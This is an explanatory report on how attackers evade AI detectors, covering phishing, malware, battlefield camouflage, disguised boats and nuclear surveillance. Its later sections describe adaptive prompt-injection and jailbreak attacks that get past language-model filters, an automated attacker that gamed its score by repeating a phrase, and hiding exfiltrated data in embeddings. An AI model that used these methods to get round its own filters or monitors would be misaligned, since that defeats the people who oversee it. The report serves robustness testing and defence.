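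A search for exact wording would find the nine copied comments, but attackers can rephrase a message. A broader search would catch more but also cause some false alarms, because security researchers keep examples of these messages and programmers write legitimate instructions for AI coding assistants. Someone also has to run the search and act on the result before trusting the model's verdict. If a model refuses to examine a file, for example, the system could send the file to a human analyst instead of letting it through. Fetterman recommends keeping language models in the process but building tools that treat any text in a file as evidence and never as an instruction.

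Other evasions often leave no comparable clue. A phisher who removes a logo adds nothing for a defender to search for, and many harmless pages have no logo either.

### Why successful evasions go uncounted

A detector keeps a record of the attacks it blocks, but a successful evasion may go unrecorded unless a victim or another detector notices it. Suppose attackers send 1,000 disguised files, a detector blocks 900, and victims later report ten of the 100 that got through. The defender now knows of 910 disguised files, ten of which got through, and calculates an evasion rate of about 1%, when the real rate is 10%.

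Apruzzese and colleagues' sample has a gap of this kind. It contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would leave out any phishing page that the detector confidently judged harmless. Those are the most successful evasions, and a skilled attacker would aim for them. The sample is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but much weaker evidence that they don't use sophisticated ones.

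The counts of AI-related malware have gaps too. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers 405 samples that used AI in some way, including many that had nothing to do with evasion. Only 12 had appeared on computers running the company's protection software. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or files submitted by researchers. This finding is a useful check on alarming headlines, and it runs against the commercial interest of a company that sells protection. But the count can't include malware that nobody has recognised yet, and it may miss attacks on other companies' customers.

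Even when defenders discover a missed attack, they may not be able to tell why the detector missed it. Yuan and colleagues point out that only the phisher could confirm what a page's unusual features were for. A phisher might have blurred a logo on purpose, for example, or copied a poor image. The researchers also had no access to the commercial detector, so they couldn't restore the logo and see whether the verdict changed. The Beers with Talos podcast episode *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, with Fetterman, makes a similar point about AI features in malware: finding out whether they work takes more investigation than finding them.

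It is even harder to tell whether an attacker used gradients, because calculating which part of a page to change may produce the same page as guessing. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for forensic methods to detect it. Their argument about cost still gives some reason to think such attacks are rare, at least against phishing detectors. If detectors got better at recognising pages with blurred or missing logos, phishers would have more reason to invest in better methods.

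## Can vehicles, ships and weapons be hidden from AI surveillance?

Hiding a truck is harder than disguising a phishing page, where an attacker can blur a logo in seconds and send the same page to thousands of people. Soldiers have to work on the truck itself, which must still carry its load along a road that cameras, heat sensors and radars may all be watching. But some of what these sensors measure is easy to change.

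### What the sensors measure

A learned detector for camera images uses whatever features its labelled training pictures share. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, a June 2026 report on Russian camouflage, the Belgian robotics specialist Geert De Cubber lists colours, patterns, textures and gradients as such features. For Russian trucks, these would include forest-green paint and the letter Z that marks the invasion force. Other sensors measure other properties, and the owner's options for avoiding detection differ for each.

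| What the sensor measures | Cheap to change | Hard to change |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, markings and outline | Paint, nets, objects laid on top | The size and form that the job requires |
| Heat | Adding a heat source to a dummy | The heat of a running engine |
| Radar echo | Adding a reflector to a small object | The echo of a large metal vehicle |
| Motion | Waiting, or taking another route | Reaching the destination on time |
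| Surroundings | Parking among similar vehicles | Tracks, crews and support vehicles |

Adding a signal is generally easier than removing one, as it was with keywords in malicious PDFs, and this favours decoys over concealment.

### Decoys and disguises in Ukraine

Many deceptions in the war have targeted people. War on the Rocks describes footage of mannequins in a Ukrainian trench south of Kharkiv drawing fire from Russian tanks. According to Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers that played recorded Ukrainian voices behind Russian lines before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recounts that in January 2025, as a member of a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk, he pretended over the radio to be in a trench. Two Russian soldiers came out to check within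 two minutes, and the Ukrainians learned who held the trench. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, from December 2026, describes Russian troops leaving dummy weapons in plain view near well-hidden real ones, presumably so that drone operators waste time and drones on the dummies.

The clearest case of a disguise meant for machines appeared in late May 2026, when photographs showed Russian supply trucks covered in black and white stripes. A Russian military blogger, quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), said the paint was meant to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. People can easily see that a striped truck is a truck, so the paint is almost certainly not meant for them. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that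 the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the detector's training images. He expected any one pattern to work only briefly, because developers would retrain the detector on thousands of images of striped trucks. The Russians could then change the paint, and a truck with a swirling pattern had already appeared.

Russia had tried similar measures on aircraft in 2023, when its air force laid car tyres on the wings of parked planes. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising such planes. Her statement is some of the best public evidence that this kind of disguise works, but she gave no figures. Russian forces also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at their bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

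It isn't always clear whether a decoy is meant to fool people or machines. In November 2026, the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported that Russian troops were setting up false firing positions with mannequins to distract drones that use machine vision (*росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ*, 2026). The trench south of Kharkiv had held much the same dummies years earlier, but those were meant to fool human gunners. Russia also receives growing numbers of inflatable military vehicles from China, according to *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026). They are meant to attract Ukrainian drones, which may have a human pilot, an automated target finder or both.

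No published figures compare how often drones find striped and unstriped trucks. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that its developers keep adapting and that a human authorises every strike. The US-made Hornet drone reportedly lets an operator choose among objects that its software may have flagged, so one person could supervise several drones. Stripes would be most useful against the software, because a busy operator may never look at a truck that it doesn't flag. An operator who does look will recognise the truck. People still fly the drones remotely, though software is likely to take over more of the work, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says much also depends on whether the drone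 carries a thermal camera and whether the paint hides heat.

Decoys can be worthwhile even if they fool defenders only briefly. Russia sends cheap unarmed drones alongside its armed Shaheds, and Maurin cites media reports that these decoys made up half of the swarms. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which returns a strong radar echo and makes the drone resemble a Shahed on radar. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends more than fifty times what the decoy cost. Ukraine responded in part with a cheaper interceptor, the $2,500 Sting drone.

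Maurin founded a company that makes decoys, so he has an interest in their success. But he acknowledges that he has only proposed their effect on automated classifiers, not observed it. He also expects a detector trained on confirmed decoys to recognise their signatures when they reappear.

### Disguised boats

The lens changes how large a drone seems to a radar, but not the drone's speed or heading. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, November 2026) uses that difference to examine how a port might pick out an attacking uncrewed boat among ordinary traffic. Houthi forces in Yemen have attacked merchant ships with uncrewed boats, some of them fishing boats, and have put dummies on board that can pass for a crew.

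The port in the study has a camera with a learned detector that classifies each boat by type, and a radar that tracks movement but can't distinguish boat types. Small boats don't have to carry a transponder, and those that do can report a false type.

An attacker can aim either to keep the camera from detecting the boat (suppression) or to make the camera label it as a fishing, sailing or recreational craft (disguise). A port can counter suppression with a simple "presence check" that raises an alarm if the radar tracks a boat where the camera reports none. This check does not catch disguise, because both sensors report a boat.

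Reifschneider first digitally added patterned patches to pictures of boats. Without patches, the detectors found 91–96% of uncrewed boats. Patches made with white-box access to a detector hid 18–23% of the boats it had found without them. Patches made on a related model hid 18–29%, and those made on a model of a different design hid 5–8%. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 images, so small differences mean little. None of the 420 attempts made a detector label a hostile boat as harmless, though Reifschneider tested only one way of making patches.

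A converted fishing boat already looks like a fishing boat, so an attacker doesn't need a patch to have it labeled harmless. The rest of the study therefore assumes that the disguise works on camera, and tests whether the boat's motion reveals it.

### Checking appearance against motion

Reifschneider used two checks. One flags a boat that moves unusually fast for its apparent type. The other flags a boat that approaches the protected site unusually fast, using its closing rate:

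closing rate = speed × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the boat's course and the direct line to the site. A boat heading straight for the site has a closing rate equal to its speed, and one moving at 60 degrees to that line closes at half its speed. Pleasure boats often pass a port at speed but seldom head straight for a berth that fast, so the limit on closing rate can be much lower than the limit on speed. For recreational craft, the limits were 10.9 knots for closing rate and 21.9 knots for speed. Reifschneider set them using only harmless traffic, aiming for a false alarm rate of 5% on each check.

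There are no public recordings of how attacking boats move, so Reifschneider simulated attacks, using a week of transponder records from the US coast in June 2023 in place of radar tracks. Each simulation began with the recorded approach of a real, harmless boat. At a chosen distance from the site, between 0.5 and 12 nautical miles, a program replaced the rest of the trip with an attack run at constant speed. Any flag before that point was a false alarm on real traffic.

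The table gives the results for boats that the camera had labelled recreational and that began a direct run within four nautical miles. The false alarm rate covers all types of boat.

| Check | False alarm rate | Flagged at 10 knots | At 15 knots | At 20 knots | At 30 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.8% | 11.4% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 96.2% |
| Closing rate | 4.3% | 27.2% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 99.0% |
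| Either | 4.9% | 26.7% | 93.3% | 94.2% | 99.0% |

The low figures on the left overstate what the checks can do, because most of the flags behind them were false alarms that the harmless part of the trip would have set off even without an attack. The figures in the last row are sometimes slightly lower than those in the row above because they include a simulated attack that the closing-rate check could not score.

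False alarms were also more common for recreational boats, which matter most. The two checks together flagged 12.3% of the harmless ones, so if 200 of these approached a port in a day, about 25 would set off false alarms.

The checks miss boats that stay below both limits. A boat can do this by approaching directly at 10 knots, or at 20 knots on a slanting path if the angle is wide enough. When boats took such a slanting path from 12 nautical miles out, the checks flagged only one of 30. The path took 70 minutes, twice as long as a direct run at the same speed, which gives patrols and lookouts more time to notice the boat. When boats sped up to 30 knots on a slanting path, the speed check flagged 99% of them.

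Detection can also come too late to be useful. If a boat on the slow slanting path turned towards the site near the end, the checks usually caught the turn, but the median warning was half a minute. The checks gave no useful warning of direct runs that began within one nautical mile.

Most of the protection came from the radar and from knowing which site to protect, rather than from the camera's label. When Reifschneider applied the same limits to every type of boat, the closing-rate check's detection of recreational craft at 15 and 20 knots fell by only three to five percentage points. The label seemed to matter more for sailing boats, where detection fell from nine out of nine to none, but those nine cases came from only five recorded trips. More elaborate statistical models did worse than the two simple limits. The best of these models caught about 80% of direct runs at 15 to 20 knots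 and raised more false alarms.

These figures are useful for comparing the checks, but they don't predict how well the checks would work in a real port. The simulated boats did not weave or speed up gradually. Transponder records lack the noise and gaps of radar and leave out small boats that don't transmit. Reifschneider also assumed that the system always matches each radar track to the right boat on camera, which would be hard in a crowded harbour.

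### When a second sensor helps

The radar helps because the attacker can't falsify its measurement of speed and direction. PercepGuard, an earlier system for self-driving cars, also compares an object's label with its motion, but takes both from the same camera, so an attack on the camera can corrupt both. Some ship-monitoring methods have the same weakness because they read a vessel's type and track from one transponder message, which the sender controls. With an independent radar, an attacker has to actually move harmlessly to appear harmless, at least until the last moments. Fast movement towards the target is close to what Tong and colleagues call a conserved feature, since an attacker who gives it up loses time.

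A second sensor helps less if the opponent can fake a signal for it too. *Без права на ошибку* (2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, describes a drone operator's screen on which only two of several targets are real. The others are heat traps, a plywood and canvas dummy, and false radio emitters. A dummy with its own heater and transmitter could deceive a camera, a thermal camera and a radio receiver at once, though it would cost more than plywood alone.

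How a system combines its sensors also affects how easy it is to evade. Reifschneider's port raises an alarm if either check finds something wrong, so an attacker has to pass both. But if a drone attacks only when its camera and its thermal sensor both recognise a truck, the truck's crew needs to defeat only one of them. Requiring agreement makes the truck easier to hide, but it also protects the drone against crude decoys.

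### Could AI find hidden nuclear weapons?

Nuclear deterrence depends partly on weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate. Russia and China keep some missiles on large trucks, and several countries keep missiles on submarines. If AI surveillance could find all of these, an attacker might hope to destroy them in a single strike.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a 2026 essay by pimpale, argues that a strike to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces could become feasible in the mid-2030s, because AI would speed up military research and make large networks of satellites and missile defences affordable. Even if the opponent had already moved its launchers out of their bases, satellites and automated image analysis could find most of them. But the essay argues that a strike without warning would be most feasible, because in peacetime most mobile launchers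 sit in known garrisons and most submarines are in port. The attacker would then have to find only a few submarines at sea, and disguising launchers on the road would not help the opponent because they would be hit before they left their garrisons.

Ordinary satellite cameras can see the ground for only about 30% of the hours in a year because of darkness and cloud, so tracking launchers requires radar (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*). Under a 2007 US plan, each additional radar satellite would have cost about $1 billion. A small commercial one now costs $5–10 million. It can cover only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit, but hundreds or thousands of them could watch continuously.

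### Few examples, many look-alikes

*Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* (Loss and Johnson, 2019) responds to earlier warnings of this kind by pointing out that pictures of missile launchers for training a detector are scarce, while pictures of trucks are abundant. If a training set has 10 launchers and 9,990 trucks, a detector that calls everything a truck is 99.9% accurate but finds no launchers. Developers can add artificial images of launchers, but then the detector will also flag more trucks that look like launchers. The opponent can also change what a launcher looks like.

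They wrote that AI could not learn rich concepts from a few examples or work out an object's function from its appearance, but AI systems have improved greatly at both since 2019. Better recognition still does not help if the picture does not show the distinguishing features. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet programme in the 1980s to develop a mobile missile whose launcher looked identical to a common articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Even the sharpest satellite picture could not have shown a difference between the two.

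Even a very accurate detector can produce many false targets when look-alikes greatly outnumber launchers. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a detector that misidentified only 0.01% of other vehicles as launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. The estimate depends heavily on how far other intelligence can narrow the search. If an attacker could confine the search to roads near a garrison, with perhaps 10,000 vehicles per launcher, the detector would produce one false target for each real one.

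Fetter and Sankaran also cite an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program that performed poorly in a test even though nobody was trying to deceive it. Its developers had trained it on sensor data showing a single missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data showing several missiles from almost directly above, it was right 25% of the time but reported a 90% success rate.

Submarines are harder to find because the ocean is so large. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and stay within range of Russia. Fetter and Sankaran imagine a magnetic sensor, better than any in use, that reliably detects a submarine five kilometres away. Searching the whole area once a day would still take 10,000 drone aircraft flying constantly. Such sensors could be more useful in a narrow strait, or for following a submarine already located.

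Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that AI may help those who hide more than those who search. A country knows what its own forces look like to a sensor, so it can train software to produce convincing false signals. The searcher has to learn from incomplete data, some of it planted. Combining data from many sensors is also error-prone when there are many objects to tell apart, and a hider could exploit those errors. Their argument was a forecast, and most decoys in Ukraine are much simpler than the software-generated signals they described.

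### How complete must detection be?

An attacker planning a disarming strike would have to find nearly every weapon. Loss and Johnson argue that the prospect of even one surviving warhead would make any leader hesitate. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one launcher survives. If the attacker's chance rises to 99.9% per launcher, that falls to about 10%. In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because a disguise that worked for one launcher would probably work for many. In the 1991 hunt for Iraqi Scuds, the coalition could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

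The attacker would also get only one attempt. Fetter and Sankaran note that American engineers had to modify the Patriot missile defence system's software eleven times during the 1991 war before the system worked against the missiles it actually faced. The developers of Ukraine's drones can likewise retrain their software after a new paint pattern appears, but an attacker could not retrain a detector during a disarming strike.

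Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, replied that an attacker needs only a "window of opportunity", a moment when it happens to know where enough of the weapons are. Analysts could check the AI's findings against other intelligence and send drones for a closer look. These checks would remove many false targets, but they would help less with launchers the software had missed, because analysts might not think to look for them.

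The 2026 essay relies on missile defence to deal with weapons that survive. It counts 44 interceptors in current American defences, each with a 55% chance of success. Firing four at each incoming missile would cover 11 missiles, and even if each interceptor succeeded or failed independently, there would be a 37% chance that at least one missile got through. The essay calls these defences grossly inadequate and predicts that AI will make thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in orbit affordable. Much of its argument therefore depends on shooting weapons down rather than finding them.

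### What each side would need to show

Those who think AI will expose nuclear forces would need to show that a search can find nearly all of them at once, with few enough false targets for the weapons available, against an opponent using unfamiliar countermeasures. A high detection rate on stored satellite pictures would not show this. Exercises might not either, since Fetter and Sankaran point out that countries may hide their best countermeasures in peacetime.

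Those who think the forces will stay hidden need evidence that decoys and disguises work against human analysts and several kinds of sensor used together. They also need to show that enough launchers and submarines leave their bases before an attack, since no disguise protects a launcher in a known garage. Governments keep most of this evidence secret, so outsiders are unlikely to settle the dispute.

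A government may also act on fear before anyone knows which side is right. Kallenborn gives the example of Russian officials who see American bombers disperse and cannot tell whether the United States fears a strike or is preparing one. Loss and Johnson doubt that AI can find everything, but they accept that a leader might consider an imperfect search good enough, especially if that leader has too much confidence in missile defence. They add that countries with small arsenals might respond by letting local commanders decide when to launch, which would make accidental nuclear war more likely even if the surveillance did not work.

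## How is resistance to evasion measured?

Researchers have tested spam filters and openly published malware detectors for two decades, but outsiders cannot test the software that governments might use to hunt for missile launchers. Many of the resistance figures that researchers published were later found to be far too high. In most of these cases, the researchers had not properly adapted their attacks to the detector they were testing.

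### Detection before and after an attack

Suppose a detector catches 970 of 1,000 malicious messages that researchers collected last year, a detection rate of 97%, at a threshold that gives a false alarm rate of 1%. This is a static test, because nobody changes the messages in response to the detector. The researchers then run an adaptive attack, in which a program rewrites each of the 970 messages, submits the new version, checks the result and tries again. The program gets 600 of them through. The detector now catches 370 of the original 1,000, so its detection rate under attack is 37%.

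The threshold has to stay the same in both tests, or the two detection rates can't be compared. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) advises researchers to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, so that others can compare results.

The attack success rate describes the result from the attacker's side, and it depends on what the researchers count. Of the 970 messages the detector originally caught, the program got 600 through, or 62%. Including the 30 that the detector missed from the start, 630 of 1,000 pass, or 63%. If 50 of the rewritten messages no longer make sense to a reader and are counted as failures, the rate falls to 580 of 1,000, or 58%.

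None of these figures shows how hard the attacker had to work. For that, researchers can report the detection rate at several budgets:

| Tests allowed per message | Messages still caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 970 | 97% |
| 1 | 930 | 93% |
| 10 | 700 | 70% |
| 100 | 370 | 37% |

The rate is still falling in the last row, so 37% is only the point at which the researchers stopped.

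They can also report the number of tests per success. Suppose the 600 messages that got through took an average of 20 tests each, and the program gave up on the other 370 after 100 tests each. It ran 49,000 tests in all, or about 82 per success. The average of 20 is much lower because it leaves out the failures, which also took the attacker time. Apruzzese and colleagues pointed out that a count of tests still leaves out money and working hours.

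### The steps of a sound test

A convincing test of a detector has five steps:

1. State the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget. For example, the attacker might want to deliver a working phishing page, know the filter's design but not its weights, and have 100 tests per page.
2. Attack the detector's own score. An attack that someone designed for a different detector shows little about what an informed attacker could do to this one.
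3. Confirm that the altered item still works.
4. Try several methods, and count an item as evasive if any of them succeeds.
5. Give skilled people the details of the detector and enough time to break it.

The fourth step can change the result a great deal. Suppose the 600 evasions in the example came from two methods. One got 400 messages through and the other got 350 through, including 150 that both got through. A researcher who tried only one method would have reported a detection rate of 57% or 62%, depending on the method.

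Carlini and Wagner test a detector against three attackers. One doesn't know the detector exists, one knows everything about it, and one knows how it was trained but has to practise on a surrogate detector. If the unaware attacker evades the detector, there is no need to test the other two. If the attacker with full knowledge can't evade it, the one with a surrogate shouldn't be able to either.

That last inference depends on the attack making good use of the knowledge. North and colleagues' port-scanning program probably failed to do this against decision trees.

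### Weak attacks and poorly chosen aims

Carlini and Wagner examined ten proposed detectors of adversarial examples, taken from seven papers, and evaded all ten. The adversarial examples in their tests were images altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but an image classifier mislabels them.

Some of the detectors had done well only because they had been tested against weak attacks. One detector examined the inner layers of the classifier and caught 99% of the images that two simple attacks produced. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack that was not designed to avoid the detector. The best version they could train caught 81% of those images and also flagged 28% of ordinary ones.

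Another detector worked because of a quirk in the data. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each digit sits in the middle of its frame, so the border pixels are nearly always exactly zero. Attacks usually made these pixels slightly brighter, and the detector picked up the difference. An attacker who knew this could leave the border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

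To attack a detector directly, they added its score to the attacker's aim. For one detector, the attack had to solve this problem:

minimise (size of the change)² + *c* × (classifier term + detector term)

The classifier term falls as the classifier gets closer to giving the wrong label the attacker wants. The detector term falls as the detector scores the image as more normal, and reaches zero once the image scores as more normal than half of the training images. The number *c* weights these two terms against the size of the change. The attack worked, but on the handwritten digits it needed changes almost twice as large as without the detector, and people could begin to notice them. Two other detectors were neural networks trained to recognise altered images. Direct attacks on these succeeded every time, with changes only 10–13% larger than without a detector.

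A badly chosen detector term can make a detector seem more resistant than it is. One detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged any image on which the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first added this variation directly to the attack's objective, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. They found that the measure of variation was badly scaled, so no value of *c* balanced it against the other terms. They then searched for images that many fixed versions of the classifier would all mislabel in the same way, which left little variation to detect. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

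That detector was still the best of the ten, which a success rate alone would not have shown. On the colour photographs, the attacker had to make changes about five times as large to evade it, though people still couldn't see them.

### Hidden gradients

Neural networks at first seemed hard to evade in Biggio and colleagues' 2013 tests, an early case of a hidden gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that such cases had become common. Many new defences made the gradient useless to standard attacks but did not remove the weakness it would have revealed.

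Suppose a malware detector rounds its score to the nearest whole number. A small change to a file lowers the true score from 4.2 to 4.0, but the reported score is 4 both times, so the gradient appears to be zero. The attack stops there, and the researchers conclude that the detector is robust. A larger change of the same kind would have lowered the reported score to 3, and the detector would have accepted the file.

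The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways in which a defence can hide its gradient:

- It includes a step with no usable slope, such as rounding, or calculations that give a wrong slope.
- It changes the network or the input at random, so the slope differs each time the attacker calculates it.
- It puts each item through many rounds of calculation, over which the slope shrinks almost to nothing or becomes enormous.

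An attacker can often get around the first type by replacing the step with a smooth approximation, and around the second by averaging over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues developed techniques for all three types. They examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and circumvented seven.

After that, designers more often tried to attack their own defences, but many did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences that their designers had already tried to test with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because someone has to tailor each one to the defence.

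*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) qualifies that conclusion by describing a program that automatically builds an attack for each defence. In tests on 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more evasive images than a standard set of attacks did on ten of them, and it did about as well or better on the other 14. Such a program makes a good first test, but a specialist might still break a defence that the program can't.

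### Comparing an informed attacker with random noise

Wanger (2026), in *VectorSmuggle*, measured how much of an evasion is due to knowledge of the detector and how much any change of the same size would have achieved. The detectors in the study guard databases of embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that each represent the meaning of a passage of text. Companies keep embeddings of their internal documents so that a language model can find relevant passages. An insider could smuggle out data by hiding it in small changes to these numbers.

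Wanger trained two standard detectors on unaltered embeddings to flag unusual ones. Wanger then added random noise to one group of test embeddings and changed another group by the same amount, using full knowledge of the detector to calculate the changes.

The results are AUC ("area under the curve") scores. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen altered item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

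| Size of change | One-Class SVM, random noise | One-Class SVM, informed attack | Isolation Forest, random noise | Isolation Forest, informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.580 | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.404 |
| 0.10 | 0.691 | 0.000 | 0.484 | 0.327 |
| 0.20 | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.556 | 0.215 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.890 | 0.103 |

At the largest size, the One-Class SVM perfectly separated noisy embeddings from clean ones. Under the informed attack, it scored the altered embeddings as more normal than the clean ones. A defender who noticed this could start flagging embeddings that look too normal, so a careful attacker would aim for the middle of the normal range.

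The Isolation Forest seems to resist a little better, partly because the attack on it was weaker. Wanger attacked it by trying random directions, but followed the gradient to attack the One-Class SVM. The embeddings prepared against the One-Class SVM fooled the Isolation Forest better than those made to attack it directly, with an AUC of 0.000 at the largest size. Testing only the direct attack would therefore have overstated the Isolation Forest's resistance.

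The experiment leaves out the third step of a sound test, which is to check whether the informed changes could still carry hidden data. Wanger says that this is a separate question. The figures therefore show that the detectors can be fooled, but not how often attackers could smuggle data past them. Wanger also uses the figures to argue for a rival defence he designed, based on digital signatures.

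AUC has its own drawback, because it averages over all thresholds and a defender has to choose one. In another of Wanger's tests, the Isolation Forest had an AUC of 0.638 against slight random noise. It caught 31.7% of the altered embeddings at a false alarm rate of 5%, but only 9.8% at 1%. These rates are rough, because the test used only 41 clean embeddings, and 1% of 41 is less than half an embedding. Measuring a false alarm rate of 1% properly takes at least hundreds of harmless items.

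A badly measured false alarm rate can make a detector look robust. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested detectors that flag an image if its features inside a neural network are far from those of the training images. One detector seemed to withstand an attack aimed at it, but its threshold came from the same images used to build it. On new images, its false alarm rate was 77%, so it would flag many attacks even if it couldn't distinguish them from ordinary images.

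Borji set the threshold of another such detector properly, using separate images, for a false alarm rate of 5%. The detector flagged every image from an attack that was not designed to evade it. When the attack was also designed to reduce the detector's distance measure, the detector flagged none of the images, and at least 99% of them still achieved the attacker's goal. A second copy of the detector, built from images the attacker had not used, did no better.

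### Stored attacks on language model filters

By 2025, many researchers who defended language models had gone back to static tests, running their defence on a public set of old attacks and reporting how few succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published that October, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 such defences adaptively. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one defence, the designers had trained a model on examples of prompt injection and reported an attack success rate of 2% on a public benchmark. The adaptive attack raised this to 96%.

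Four of the 12 defenses are learned detectors that filter text before or after a language model processes it. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office work such as handling messages and booking travel. The attacker can plant text in the material the agent reads. The attack succeeds if this text gets past the filter and makes the agent carry out the attacker's task.

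The adaptive attack was an automated search in which one language model proposed new versions of the text, another rated how close each had come to success, and the program built on the most promising ones. The program had access to the filter's confidence score and could run up to 800 tests per case. The static attack used a single template from the benchmark. The table gives the results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

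| Filter | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median tests per success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard was the most resistant, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a filter. PromptGuard hardly interfered with ordinary work but stopped very few attacks. The comparison would be fairer if all four filters had the same false alarm rate, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the more resistant ones would keep their advantage if adjusted to allow normal work. The median numbers of tests leave out failed searches, so they understate how many tests an attacker needs, as the average of 20 did in the earlier example.

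The static test was even less informative when the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini. The template never worked on this model, with or without a filter, so every filter would have appeared perfect. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases without a filter. With a filter, it succeeded in 81% of cases for Protect AI, 75% for PromptGuard, 56% for Model Armor and 49% for PIGuard. The researchers left out some cases that Protect AI had made impossible, so the 81% doesn't mean that this filter made the agent easier to attack.

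An automated attack can also produce false successes. In a test of another defence, the attacking program earned a higher score the more likely the model was to produce a certain phrase. The program learned to repeat the phrase many times, since language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised its score but was not evidence of how well the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the apparent successes by hand.

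### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants did not know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. The contest and the automated search both covered 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For every combination, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

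This comparison favours the people, because up to 500 of them could try each combination and the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 combinations, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The evidence is therefore stronger for recruiting many people than for expecting a typical person to beat the search. The search also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose attacks, and it might do considerably better with one of today's models.

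The contest produced some odd success rates when the researchers counted submissions instead of combinations. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard in place. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who entered each challenge and how much practice they had. Many entries in an open contest also come from beginners, whose failures lower the success rate even though the defence is no stronger.

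### Repeated attempts

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark listed by the machine learning conference ICML, measures what an attacker gains from trying again. It sets language models against each other in 21 scenarios. The defending model has a job, such as answering support tickets or assessing a research paper, and the attacking model writes some of the text the defender has to process. The attacker wins if the defender does something forbidden, such as revealing a password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers all the earlier ones, while the defender starts afresh each time. The defenders are general language models rather than dedicated detectors, but tests of detectors also have to settle how many attempts the attacker gets and what each side remembers.

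| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in the first round | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test with one attempt per attack would have found almost no successful evasions. The success rate was still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues set the limit to reduce computing costs.

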